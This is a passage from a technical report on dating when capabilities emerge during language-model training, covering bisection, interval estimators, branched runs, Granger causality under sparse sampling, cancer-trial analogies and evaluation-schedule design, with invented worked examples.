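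Starting with equal probabilities again assumes that fine-tuning has no effect on the onset. A developer who expected fine-tuning to produce the skill might start with an 80% probability that the onset came after fine-tuning. The three results would still raise the probability that it came before fine-tuning from 20% to 87%. The method also assumes that the model keeps the capability once it appears, that errors are independent and that every test is equally reliable. But tests near the onset are less reliable, because scores there are close to the pass mark.

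### Combining several runs

Bisection finds when a capability appeared in one run, but it may appear at a different step in a run with different starting weights. Billa trained each of the six small models with three random seeds. The step at which a model learned a hard task, such as multiplication, typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. In the invented record, the model learned unit conversion only 500 to 750 steps before fine-tuning, so the order could easily differ in another run.

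Suppose the developer repeats the run with four new seeds, starts fine-tuning at the same step each time, and tests unit conversion on a different schedule in some runs. For run 1, the table gives the interval from before the bisection.

| Run | Last failed test | First passed test | Order relative to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 14,000 | Undetermined |
| 2 | 11,000 | 13,000 | Before |
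| 3 | 13,000 | 15,000 | After |
| 4 | 10,000 | 12,000 | Before |
| 5 | 14,000 | 16,000 | After |

The capability seems to appear after fine-tuning in three of the five runs if we date its onset by first detection. Turnbull's estimator, which Bruce Turnbull published in 1976, instead finds the distribution of onsets that makes the observed intervals most likely. It starts with a guess about how common onsets are in each part of training, divides each run among the parts of its interval in proportion to that guess, and averages the results across runs to get a new guess. It repeats the last two steps until the guess stops changing.

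For these five runs, the estimator places a third of the onsets between steps 11,000 and 12,000, a sixth in each of the next two 1,000-step spans, and a third between 14,000 and 15,000. By this estimate, half of the onsets come before fine-tuning. Run 1 is split evenly between before and after fine-tuning because the data from the other runs don't favor either half of its interval.

With few runs, the estimator can greatly understate the uncertainty. Given only runs 1 and 2, it would put every onset between steps 12,000 and 13,000, the only span that both intervals contain. This would imply that both models learned the skill before fine-tuning, although the model in run 1 could have learned it at step 13,500 and the model in run 2 at step 11,500.

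The method assumes that the onsets in all the runs come from the same distribution, that the tests make no errors, and that the timing of the tests is unrelated to the onset. A developer who adds a test whenever the training loss drops may break this last assumption, because the drop may be a sign of the new capability.

Staggered schedules help because they produce intervals that partly overlap. When every run has the same schedule, as in Pythia, the estimator can only count how many onsets fall into each gap between evaluations. The estimator can still include runs that never learn the task, as intervals with no upper end. Leaving these runs out would make the typical onset look too early, because the slowest runs are the most likely to be missing.

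### Fitting a change point to the scores

A change-point model uses the scores instead of only passes and failures. It fits one pattern to the scores up to some unknown step and another to the scores after it, and picks the step that gives the best fit. This doesn't help much if a score jumps from one level to another between two tests, since any step between them fits equally well. A gradual rise provides more information about when the change happened.

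Suppose the correct answers to the unit-conversion questions all have three digits, and the developer rescores the model's old answers digit by digit. Up to step 8,000, the model got 10% of the digits right, no better than guessing.

| Step | Digits right | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 3% |
| 12,000 | 72% | 37% |
| 14,000 | 100% | 100% |

The simplest suitable curve is a flat line at 10% followed by a straight climb. Between steps 10,000 and 12,000, the score rose by 20 percentage points per 1,000 steps. Extending that line in both directions puts the start of the climb at about step 8,900 and 79% digit accuracy, enough for half of the answers to be fully right, at about step 12,370. The second estimate agrees with the bisection and required no new tests.

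The agreement is this close because the example is invented. In a real record, two points on the climb would not be enough to check whether it was straight, and noise in either would shift the estimate. A sensible developer would take the result as a reason to test the checkpoint at 13,000 rather than rely on the estimate alone. Reusing the same questions at every checkpoint also makes the errors similar across tests, so standard formulas will overstate the precision of the estimated step.

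According to the fitted line, the model started to improve at about step 8,900 but could not reliably convert units until about 3,500 steps later. Billa found a similar gap in real models by tracking the log-probability of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it). This score reached the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. At that midpoint, the models typically got only 0–15% of the answers right.

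### Internal changes that come first

Some measurements of a model's internal activity also change before its behavior does. Billa compared five such measures and found that the clearest signal came from RankMe, the measure behind the early fall in dimensions described before. Billa recorded the activity of the final layer on 200 examples and broke it down into independent directions. If p_i is the share of the total strength that belongs to direction i, then

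RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

Activity spread equally over four directions gives a RankMe of 4, while activity concentrated in one direction gives a value near 1. In Billa's small models, RankMe fell within the first 200 to 1,000 steps. For the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), Billa reports that in every case RankMe reached its low point before the model learned the task.

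That result depends on how Billa defined learning. The table shows how often the low point came first under two definitions. The accuracy column falls slightly short of "every case" for the two largest models, probably because it includes easier task versions that the headline figure excludes.

| Parameters | Learned at 50% accuracy | Learned at the log-probability midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 100% | 100% |
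| 1.8 million | 100% | 89% |
| 7.4 million | 100% | 33% |
| 25.2 million | 89% | 33% |
| 85 million | 89% | 22% |

Billa prefers accuracy because a model at the log-probability midpoint usually can't do the task yet. This is a good reason if the question is when the model can do the task. But it also means the internal change often came after the model had started to improve and so was not the earliest sign.

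You can't date a capability from the low point either, because the delay between the two varies widely. RankMe fell at about the same time for every task, but the models learned to multiply single digits between steps 400 and 1,600. The four that learned to multiply two-digit numbers did so between steps 43,000 and 56,000. The depth of the fall separated easy tasks from hard ones, but among the hard tasks it predicted the order of learning no better than chance.

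Billa also checked whether the number of checkpoints affected the result. The RankMe records had 206 checkpoints for the two smallest models and between 76 and 126 for the others. At every spacing, RankMe reached its low point before the model learned the hard tasks, although Billa notes that wider spacing can shift the low point by a few hundred steps. This comparison changes model size along with spacing, whereas removing checkpoints from the 206-checkpoint records would have tested spacing alone. A shift of a few hundred steps could hardly matter for tasks that took thousands of steps to learn, but it could reverse the order for single-digit multiplication in the 85-million-parameter model, which learned it by step 500.

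Billa's second kind of evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activity. Just before the smallest model learned to multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers, a probe predicted the right character 76% of the time, while the model got 44% of the answers fully right. This doesn't show hidden knowledge, because a probe with 76% accuracy per character would get 0.76³, or 44%, of three-digit answers fully right if its errors were independent. The evidence is stronger for copying five tokens, where the probe was right 81% of the time. By the same calculation, it would get about 35% of full answers right, while the model got none right.

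Internal activity can also change without any visible change in ability. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared internal activity with accuracy on a test of subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". In OLMo 1B, accuracy had mostly leveled off by 33 billion tokens, but the activity kept changing up to 3 trillion. Dating the ability by the last large internal change would put it far too late.

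Bayazit and colleagues then used a crosscoder to look for the features behind the ability. A crosscoder describes the activity of several checkpoints using one shared set of features, so they could compare how much a feature contributed to correct answers at each checkpoint. In Pythia 1B, they compared checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature that mattered only at 4 billion could have formed at any point after 1 billion and faded at any point before 286 billion, so its onset, like a capability's, can only be given as an interval.

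In the invented record, an internal change at step 11,000 could have helped the developer decide where to look, but only testing the model on unit conversion at step 13,000 would have shown whether it learned the skill before fine-tuning.

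## How to tell whether the intervention caused the capability

In the invented record, the model learned to solve logic puzzles between steps 18,000 and 20,000, after fine-tuning began at step 13,000. Fine-tuning certainly began first, but that doesn't show that it taught the model this skill. The model might have learned it at about the same time without fine-tuning. Models gain many abilities during a long run, so an intervention partway through will come before some of them by coincidence.

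Another change may have started at the same step as the intervention. This is common in mid-training, which developers often treat as a "cooldown" phase, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026). For example, the Apertus team changed the data and began lowering the learning rate at the same time, and the EvoLM results suggest that lowering the learning rate could raise math scores by itself.

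### Granger causality

Granger causality is a statistical test that looks for causes in the timing of recorded data. One series of measurements, x, Granger-causes another, y, if the past of x improves predictions of y beyond what the past of y already allows. Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, give the usual score:

F(x→y) = log(error variance using only the past of y / error variance using the past of both)

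Suppose a developer predicts each benchmark score from the earlier scores, with an error variance of 4. Adding the earlier rewards to the prediction lowers the variance to 3. The score for this improvement is log(4/3), or about 0.29. It would be zero if the earlier rewards didn't improve the prediction.

The test is meant for quantities that keep fluctuating, such as reward and a benchmark score during reinforcement learning. It is little use for an intervention that starts once, because anything else that changed at the same step would improve the predictions just as much. The standard version also assumes that both series vary around a stable average, but a capability score usually rises and then levels off.

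Measuring too infrequently can also make a simple causal link look like two quantities affecting each other at once, as Granger warned in 1969. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, explain that sampling brain recordings too slowly can suggest a link that doesn't exist or hide a real one. They found that Granger causality decays exponentially once the time between measurements exceeds the delay between cause and effect.

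A simple example shows why. Suppose half of any change in x carries over to the next step, and y copies the previous value of x, with some noise in both. If a researcher records every step, a rise of 1 in x predicts a rise of 1 in y at the next record. With records five steps apart, it predicts a rise of only 0.5⁴, or 0.06. Detecting an effect that small would take at least 256 times as many records, and Pythia has only 154 checkpoints per model. (The decay isn't always smooth. Barnett and Seth found some sampling intervals at which a link nearly disappears, and cases in which sparser sampling makes a link easier to detect.)

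*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three variables. V3 affects V1 one step later, and V1 affects V2 one step after that. V3 has no other influence on V2. If a researcher records only every second step, V3 seems to affect V2 directly, because the step in which V1 passed on the influence is missing. The researcher might conclude that controlling V2 requires changing both V1 and V3, when changing V1 would be enough. V1 and V2 also seem linked at the same moment, because the missing value of V1 affected both.

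None of these errors reverses the direction of an influence. Hyttinen and colleagues show that an arrow from one variable to another appears in the sparse data only if a chain of real influences runs the same way. If V2 never affects V3, no arrow from V2 to V3 will appear at any spacing. Their result assumes that each step depends only on the one before and that the researcher has measured every common cause. Even when both assumptions hold, several causal structures can usually produce the same sparse data, so a researcher may not be able to identify the true one even with unlimited records.

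Infrequent recording can make y appear to affect x when x depends on more than its most recent value. Suppose the next value of x depends on its last two values, and the researcher records every second step. The record of x then lacks one of the two values needed to predict the next one. But y has just copied the missing value, so y helps predict x even though y has no effect on x.

Winkler and colleagues tested this kind of case in simulations with five steps of memory, in which x affected y but y never affected x. They kept only some of the time points and ran three tests, repeating the experiment 300 times. The standard test, which checks each direction separately, was the least robust. The second test subtracts the score for one direction from the score for the other. The third also runs the data backward and checks whether the apparent influence of x on y shrinks, as it should if x drives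 y. The second and third tests never produced a false direction.

These better tests still can't rule out a hidden common cause. In another simulation, a third, unrecorded series drove both x and y, and all three tests wrongly found causal links between x and y. A developer who lowers the learning rate while changing the data has the same problem.

### Branched runs

A developer can find out more directly what would have happened without the intervention by training the model without it. In a branched run, the developer starts from one saved checkpoint and continues training both with and without the intervention. Everything else stays the same, including the number of steps, the amount of text per step, the learning rate and the steps at which the model is tested. Biderman and colleagues' experiment with pronouns in Pythia was a branched run, with the original run as the branch without the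 intervention.

For the logic puzzles, the developer can return to the checkpoint at step 13,000 and train two branches from it. One switches to the fine-tuning data and the other continues with the pre-training text. Chance affects when a model learns a skill, so the developer trains five copies of each branch, shuffling the data differently for each copy, and tests all ten copies every 1,000 steps up to step 24,000.

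| Copy | First passed test with fine-tuning | First passed test without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,000 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 18,000 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 18,000 | None by 24,000 |
| 4 | 19,000 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | None by 24,000 |

One way to define the effect is as the difference in typical onset. The median first pass comes at step 18,000 with fine-tuning and at step 23,000 without it, a difference of 5,000 steps. Each median can be up to 1,000 steps late, so the difference between the true medians is between 4,000 and 6,000 steps. The median is more useful than the mean because two runs have no recorded onset.

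The effect can also be defined as the difference in the share of runs that acquire the capability. By step 24,000, all five runs with fine-tuning have acquired it, compared with three of the five without. That difference alone could easily be due to chance. The timing is much stronger evidence, because all five fine-tuned runs acquired the capability before any of the others. If fine-tuning had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 252.

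Fine-tuning therefore made the skill appear earlier, but at least three of the five models could learn it without fine-tuning, and the other two might have learned it later. The share of models that learn the skill without fine-tuning depends heavily on when the experiment ends. If it had ended at step 20,000, all five fine-tuned models and none of the others would have had the skill, and the developer might have concluded that the skill required fine-tuning.

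The result also depends on what training the other branch receives. This comparison measures the effect of switching from pre-training to fine-tuning. If the developer suspects that a few worked puzzles in the fine-tuning data made the difference, the second branch should use the same data without those puzzles. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code controls served a similar purpose.

Branching doesn't remove the problems of elicitation. If fine-tuning only teaches the model the right answer format, the fine-tuned branch will still pass the test earlier than the other branch. The developer should therefore prompt both branches with solved examples, or briefly fine-tune copies of both in the same way just before each test.

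All ten runs also inherit whatever was peculiar about the checkpoint at step 13,000. To find out whether the result holds more generally, the developer needs to branch from several original runs.

If two changes began together, two branches are not enough. A developer who wants to separate new data from a falling learning rate needs four, as in this invented mid-training experiment:

| Median onset | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
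|---|---|---|
| Old data | Step 90,000 | Step 84,000 |
| New data | Step 87,000 | Step 78,000 |

Together, the two changes bring the onset forward by 12,000 steps. The new data alone brings it forward by 3,000 steps, and the falling learning rate alone by 6,000. The remaining 3,000 appear only when the developer makes both changes, so they can't be credited to either one. Comparing just the first and last branches would have shown only the total.

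### Why both branches need the same evaluation schedule

If the developer tests one branch more often than the other, that alone can make the intervention seem to have an effect. Suppose the intervention does nothing, but the developer tests the branch with it every 500 steps and the branch without it every 4,000. The developer then detects the capability an average of 250 steps late in the first branch and 2,000 steps late in the second, so the intervention seems to make the capability appear 1,750 steps earlier.

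Cancer trials face the same issue. Many measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumor grows or the patient dies. Doctors usually date the growth by the first scan that shows it. *When you look matters* (Panageas, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2007) points out that this always overestimates the median. Suppose half of the patients' tumors have grown by week 25. With scans every 6 weeks, the measured median is week 30, and with scans every 12 weeks it is week 36. A drug can therefore look better than a drug in another trial just because doctors scanned its patients less often.

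In a cancer trial, both groups are normally scanned on the same schedule. At each scan, doctors can correctly count how many patients in each group have had tumor growth so far, even if they don't know exactly when it happened. Similarly, the measured share of branched runs with the capability is correct at every tested step if the test is accurate and models keep what they learn. Wide spacing between tests can still shift the difference between the two groups' median onset times by up to one interval in either direction, and it can hide a small effect.

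Trials usually summarize the comparison as a hazard ratio, the rate of progression or death in the treatment group divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio below 1 favors the treatment. *The frequency of assessment of progression in randomized oncology clinical trials* (Haslam, Gill and Prasad, 2021) collected 182 comparisons from three leading cancer journals. The table shows averages for the 176 with a reported hazard ratio.

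| Time between scans | Median progression-free survival, treatment | Median progression-free survival, control | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 weeks | 6.12 months | 4.47 months | 0.73 |
| 8–9 weeks | 8.90 months | 6.48 months | 0.74 |
| More than 9 weeks | 14.95 months | 11.55 months | 0.76 |

The medians more than doubled from the shortest intervals between scans to the longest, while the hazard ratios barely changed (p = .88), as we would expect if scanning the groups on the same schedule keeps the comparison between them fair. But late detection can explain only a small part of the rise in the medians. Scans 12 weeks apart detect growth about 6 weeks late on average, and the medians in the treatment groups differ by almost nine months. Patients in the trials with less frequent scans also lived much longer overall, which scan timing can't explain. Doctors probably scan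 less often when they expect a cancer to grow slowly.

For the same reason, the similar hazard ratios don't prove that the scanning interval has no effect on them. Haslam and colleagues note that trial researchers knew the disease and had some idea of how well the treatment might work when they chose the intervals. Other differences between the trials could hide a real effect of the interval.

A later meta-analysis did find that drugs looked more effective in trials with less frequent scans. Zuellig, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Staging Intervals on Progression-Free Survival in Registration Studies*, pooled 112 trials that had supported drug approvals in Switzerland, with 69,579 patients in total. The hazard ratio was 0.48 in trials with at least 8 weeks between scans and 0.58 in trials with shorter intervals (p = .005). An earlier review of breast cancer trials, which Zuellig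 and colleagues had set out to check, had suggested the opposite.

The difference probably comes largely from the mix of trials. It almost disappears when we compare trials of the same type of drug.

| Type of trial | Hazard ratio, scans less than 8 weeks apart | Hazard ratio, scans at least 8 weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.58 (51 trials) | 0.48 (61 trials) |
| Immunotherapy | 0.70 (26 trials) | 0.66 (12 trials) |
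| Small-molecule drugs | 0.43 (17 trials) | 0.45 (33 trials) |
| Antibodies | 0.55 (7 trials) | 0.55 (3 trials) |

Immunotherapy trials had the highest hazard ratios and made up about half of the trials with frequent scans, but only a fifth of those with sparse scans. The difference between frequent and sparse scans also disappeared in the 55 trials whose main outcome was progression-free survival, where both groups had a hazard ratio of 0.45. Zuellig and colleagues examined one factor at a time and couldn't explain most of the variation between trials, so their disagreement with Haslam and colleagues is only partly resolved. Neither review compared different scanning schedules within the same trial.

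AI developers can make that comparison by removing some of the tests from the records of a branched run. If the developer keeps only the tests at steps 16,000, 20,000 and 24,000 in both branches, the median difference for the logic puzzles falls from 5,000 steps to 4,000. If the developer removes the other tests only from the branch without fine-tuning, the median difference rises to 6,000 steps.

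### Changing when the intervention starts

Developers can also test for causation by starting the intervention at several different steps. In the branched run, the models learned to solve logic puzzles about 5,000 steps after fine-tuning began. If fine-tuning always takes that long to teach the skill, starting it at step 9,000 should move the onset to about step 14,000, and starting it at step 17,000 should move the onset to about step 22,000. If fine-tuning makes no difference, the onset should not move. An onset that shifts with the start of fine-tuning is unlikely to be a coincidence, but another change could still be the cause if the developer moved it along with fine-tuning.

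Liu and colleagues varied when mid-training began in small Pythia-style models. They pre-trained the models on web text for 128 billion tokens in total, and partway through replaced some of the web text with specialized data, such as code or mathematics. The control models continued with web text for the same number of tokens, with all other training details the same. They then fine-tuned each model on a task and measured its loss. The loss shows how well mid-training prepared a model for the task, but not when a capability first appeared.

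In the model with a billion parameters, mid-training on code lowered the loss on Python code after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, while mid-training on mathematics left it at 2.175. Mathematics lowered the loss on math problems from 0.942 to 0.851, but code also lowered it slightly, to 0.927. Because the gains depended on the subject of the new data, a change of data in general can't explain them. The results are averages over five repetitions of the fine-tuning, which don't show how much the losses would vary if Liu and colleagues repeated the pre-training.

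The experiments on models with 70 and 160 million parameters also varied when the code began, from 12 to 105 billion tokens into training, and its share of the mixture, from 10% to 80%. An 80% share gave the best results when the code began early, but was much worse than 10% when it began at 105 billion tokens. Raising the share did not make up for a late start. Performance was worse with 20% code starting at 63 billion tokens than with 10% starting at 42 billion, and worse still with 30% starting at 84 billion.

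The total amount of code can't explain that decline. If the mixture lasted until the end of training, the three models saw about 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens of code, so the models that started on code later saw more of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt to new data as training goes on.

The learning rate is another possible explanation, because it fell along a cosine curve during training. If it fell to zero by the end, it was at about 76% of its maximum when the earliest of those three mixtures began, 26% when the last one began, and 8% at 105 billion tokens. Models that received the code later therefore also learned from it in smaller updates. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could use the same learning rate for every starting point and train for the same number of tokens after each one.

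Liu and colleagues' comparison with continued pre-training, in which the model switches entirely to specialized data, has a similar problem. A model trained on a mixture with 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onward reached a lower loss than one switched to 100% code at 83 billion. They conclude that keeping some general text in the mixture helps, but the first model also started on code earlier, which may account for some or all of its advantage.

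A comparison can also miss an effect if it ends too early. In the 160-million-parameter model, the advantage on code appeared soon after code was added to the training data at step 6,000. Mid-training also helped the model retain its performance on web text after fine-tuning, but this benefit became visible only after about 20,000 steps.

### Changing the amount

An intervention's effect should usually also depend on how much of it the model receives. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, it compared accuracy on a task with a few examples in the prompt against accuracy after fine-tuning on that task.

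They described the results with a line that is flat until a certain pre-training loss and then rises:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the checkpoint's pre-training loss, B is the accuracy before any improvement, and A is how steeply accuracy rises. E, the point of emergence, is the loss at which accuracy begins to improve. Loss falls during training, so a higher E means the capability appears earlier.

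On MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuning raised E, the loss below which the capability appears, and more fine-tuning data raised it further. Suppose E is 1.8 without fine-tuning, 1.9 with a small set of examples and 2.0 with a large one. A checkpoint with a loss of 1.95 would then show the capability only after fine-tuning on the large set. The point in pre-training at which the capability seems to appear therefore depends on how much fine-tuning the researcher does before the test.

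Snell and colleagues applied different amounts of fine-tuning to the same checkpoints, so their results are good evidence that the fine-tuning caused the higher scores. They are weaker evidence that it created the capability. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning sped up a change in the model or brought out an ability that was already there. A small part of the rise had nothing to do with mathematical skill, because a model could get 2.6% of the GSM8K problems right by always giving the most common answer in the training set.

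### Costs and smaller runs

Each branch takes about as much compute as the part of the training it repeats. Liu and colleagues cite mid-training phases that took between 2% and 20% of a model's total training. For Apertus, the last stage of pre-training ran from 13.5 to 15 trillion tokens, so repeating it once would add 10% to the compute used for pre-training. Separating the effects of the new data and the falling learning rate would take three extra branches, which would add 30%. Running each of the four branches five times would add 190%, because the original run is already one of the 20.

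A developer can reduce the amount of extra training by ending the branches early. In the logic-puzzle example, stopping at step 20,000 instead of 24,000 would save more than a third of the training and still show that fine-tuning made the skill appear earlier. It would not show how much earlier, or that some models could learn the skill without fine-tuning. Branches also take much less compute for a short fine-tuning stage than for mid-training.

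Using smaller models saves far more computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this measure, training Liu and colleagues' largest model, which has a billion parameters and was trained on 128 billion tokens, took about one eight-thousandth as much computation as pre-training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. With models this small, a developer can train many copies, test every combination of changes and measure how much the onset varies by chance.

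Small runs can't replace large ones if the small models never acquire the capability. Snell and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem, because fine-tuning can make a capability visible in a model that otherwise performs at chance. They fitted their formula to only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and used it to predict when the larger models would start to improve without fine-tuning. The prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks.

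Snell and colleagues also used the method to compare two sets of training data. OpenLLaMA has two versions that differ only in their pre-training text, and the second begins to improve on MMLU earlier than the first. They predicted this order correctly from the smallest models of each version. A developer could use the same approach to estimate whether new data will make a capability appear earlier, without training two large models.

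The predictions don't reach very far ahead, though. Depending on the task, they worked for models with 1.9 to 4.3 times as much training computation as the largest model used to make them. Snell and colleagues also predicted that LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, would start solving problems from a difficult programming test at about 325 billion parameters. They couldn't check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

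The size of an effect may also depend on the size of the model. Liu and colleagues found that the benefit of mid-training depended on how much closer the new data was to the fine-tuning task than ordinary web text was, and that this relationship was strongest in their smaller models. A developer can therefore use small runs to identify the likely cause, then check it by training one extra branch of the large model without that change. With only one such branch, a small difference in onset could be due to chance, but if the capability still appears on time, it evidently didn't need the change.

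## How to design an evaluation schedule

Finding out after a training run what caused a capability can mean repeating part of the run. A developer can avoid some of that work by planning the tests before the run starts. The plan depends on what the developer wants to learn, because a schedule that answers one question well may be useless for another.

| Question | Tests it requires |
|---|---|
| Did the capability appear before or after a planned intervention? | One just before the intervention |
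| How quickly did it appear after the intervention? | Several soon after the intervention |
| Which of two capabilities appeared first? | Tests of both at the same steps, no further apart than the lead |
| Did the capability ever appear, even briefly? | Tests no further apart than the shortest appearance that matters |
| Is it safe to continue training? | Tests during the run, with results before the decision |

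Psychologists who follow people over months or years also have to choose how often to measure, and they seldom explain their choice. *The Importance of Temporal Design* (Timmons and Preacher, 2015) cites studies that measured people every three months, every year or every two years without justifying the interval. It also describes a case in which the interval changed the finding. In monthly surveys, adolescents tried alcohol, tobacco and marijuana in separate stages. With ten months between surveys, the tobacco stage disappeared, and the adolescents seemed to try alcohol and tobacco at about the same time.

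### Tests before and after each intervention

For a planned intervention, the most useful test is the boundary evaluation, run on the checkpoint where the intervention begins. It shows whether a capability appeared before or after that point, however far apart the other tests are. The developer should also keep that checkpoint permanently, because nobody can predict every behavior that people will later attribute to fine-tuning or, as with self-reflection, to reinforcement learning.

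The timing of the next test depends on how fast the intervention could work. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiments, most of the internal change happened within 10 to 60 steps, depending on the training method, so a first test 250 steps after the start would have come too late to show how it unfolded. One solution is to restart logarithmic spacing at each intervention, with tests 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps after it. The developer has to plan these extra checkpoints in advance, because an ordinary saving schedule would skip most of them.

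The developer can also start the interventions at different steps. If new data and a falling learning rate begin at the same step, no evaluation can be run between them. Starting the new data 1,000 steps earlier leaves room for a boundary evaluation before each change. The second evaluation shows which capabilities were present before the learning rate began to fall. Fully separating the two effects still requires branched runs, because the new data may need more than 1,000 steps to have an effect.

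### One procedure throughout the run

If the order in which two capabilities appear matters, the developer should test both at the same steps and try equally hard to elicit them. If one test allows 16 attempts per problem and the other allows only one, the capability given more attempts could seem to appear earlier for that reason alone.

The procedure should also stay the same from one checkpoint to the next, although this isn't always practical. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured persona vectors by adding each one to the model's internal activity and recording how much more strongly the model expressed the trait. For the "evil" trait in Apertus, they used a strength of 0.2 at checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 at later ones, because the earliest checkpoints produced incoherent text at the higher strength. They combined the two sets of results into one record, so any rise between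 4.2 trillion tokens and the next tested checkpoint, at 6.01 trillion, could come from the model, the higher strength or both. Testing a few checkpoints on each side of the switch at both strengths would show how much the change in strength contributed.

The developer should also fix the onset rule before the run starts by writing down the scoring method, the pass mark, the number of questions, how many passes in a row count as an onset, and how to treat a capability that disappears again. In the addition example, changing only the scoring method moved the apparent onset from one side of the start of fine-tuning to the other. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the results could pick one that supports a favored explanation, even without meaning to. The developer can still report results under other rules, as Liu and colleagues did for the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis.

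### How far apart the tests can be

Suppose d is the shortest lead that matters, and the developer tests every D steps. The chance that no test falls between the two events is 1 − d/D. To keep this chance at or below a tolerated risk e, the developer needs

1 − d/D ≤ e, which means D ≤ d/(1 − e).

The table applies the rule to a run of 24,000 steps in which the shortest lead that matters is 1,000 steps.

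| Tolerated risk | Longest spacing | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 steps | 24 |
| 10% | 1,111 steps | 22 |
| 25% | 1,333 steps | 18 |
| 50% | 2,000 steps | 12 |
| 75% | 4,000 steps | 6 |

Accepting a 10% risk eliminates only two of the 24 tests, and with ten independent comparisons at that risk, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 65%. A developer who wants to compare many capabilities may as well set D equal to d.

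A boundary evaluation makes this rule unnecessary for planned interventions. The rule is useful for determining the order in which two capabilities appear, where the "error" is a tie, and for unplanned events, such as a hardware fault discovered weeks later. It also covers capabilities that the model has only briefly, in which case d is the number of steps the capability lasts and e is the risk of missing it altogether.

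Early in training, it often makes more sense to express the lead as a ratio. Suppose capability B arises at q times the step of capability A, and each test comes at r times the step of the one before. The same reasoning on a logarithmic scale gives

r ≤ q^(1/(1 − e)).

To separate all capabilities that arise at least 20% apart, the developer can set r, the ratio between successive test steps, to 1.2. This takes about 31 tests between steps 100 and 24,000. Evenly spaced tests would have to be 20 steps apart to do the same around step 100, which would take about 1,200 tests over the run.

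The developer doesn't know the lead before the run. Timmons and Preacher call this kind of problem a chicken-and-egg problem and compare it to choosing the number of participants for a study, which also requires a guess about the size of the effect. They suggest relying on theory, earlier results and pilot studies. For a new topic, they suggest microgenetic sampling, in which researchers first measure at very short intervals to learn the shape of the change and then design a less intensive schedule around it. A developer could do this with a small model, though the lead in a larger one may differ.

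Variation between runs limits how useful it is to test a single run more often. Testing every 50 steps could show which of two hard tasks one of Billa's small models learned first, but the order might well be different with another random seed. A developer who wants a general result would do better to use some of those tests on a second run.

### Even, early and event-triggered tests

If the number of tests is fixed, testing one part of the run more often means testing the rest less often. Moskvoretskii and colleagues put nine of their 17 OLMo 3 tests in the first 84 billion tokens, 1.4% of the 6.1 trillion they covered. Persona vectors were first extractable at the test at about 13 billion tokens. The previous test was at 8.4 billion, so the vectors were detected at no more than about 1.5 times the token count at which they became extractable. With 17 evenly spaced tests, the first would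 have come at 359 billion tokens, long after the "evil" vector had reached its full effect at around 12 billion.

The table compares their schedule with two others that use the same number of tests. The last column assumes that a trait is equally likely to arise at any point in training.

| Schedule of 17 tests | First test after 10 billion tokens | Longest gap | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
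| Evenly spaced | 359 billion | 359 billion | 0.18 trillion |
| As in the persona study | 13 billion | 2.9 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| Doubling from 4 to 256 billion, then evenly spaced | 16 billion | 584 billion | 0.28 trillion |

The early tests suited a trait like "evil", which is common in online text. They were much less suited to humor, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues found had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. If humor grew stronger in the second half of the run, we can't tell when from their schedule. The mixed schedule in the last row would have dated the early vectors almost as precisely and cut the longest gap by four-fifths. Pythia's developers used the same combination to save checkpoints. The persona study did have one advantage late in the run, because it included a test at 5.9 trillion tokens, where pre-training ended, and two more soon afterward. The mixed schedule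 would need one of its late tests moved to that point.

Researchers often advise taking more measurements where the greatest change is likely. Timmons and Preacher tested this kind of advice on simulated data, using six types of curve, between 6 and 21 measurements, and five ways of spacing them. For the more complicated curves, concentrating measurements where the curve bends most generally gave the best results. An S-shaped curve, for example, rises fastest in the middle, where it is nearly straight, but bends most where it leaves the bottom and approaches the top. A developer who wants to know when a score starts to improve therefore needs tests around the lower bend. However, Timmons and Preacher were estimating the shape of curves across groups of people, so their results may not carry over to finding when a single change happens in one model.

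Event-triggered tests, which run after a signal such as a sudden fall in the training loss or a rise in reward, are useful alongside a regular schedule but risky as a replacement for it. They can catch a change that a regular schedule would miss, but they can also make changes seem to happen in the wrong order. If the developer tests for a skill only once the reward starts to climb, the tests cannot detect the skill any earlier, even if it always appears first. They also miss changes that come without a signal, just as Nghiem and colleagues' loss-based predictor missed many misaligned checkpoints.

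Another option is to test in bursts, which Timmons and Preacher describe as a way to measure both slow and fast change. Instead of testing once every 2,000 steps, the developer runs three tests 250 steps apart every 6,000 steps, which keeps the number of tests the same. The bursts show whether a capability comes and goes over a few hundred steps, but the long gaps between them make it harder to tell when the capability first appeared.

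### Testing in two stages

A developer who saves many checkpoints can delay some scheduling choices. They can first test a few checkpoints spread over the whole run, then test more between those where a result changed.

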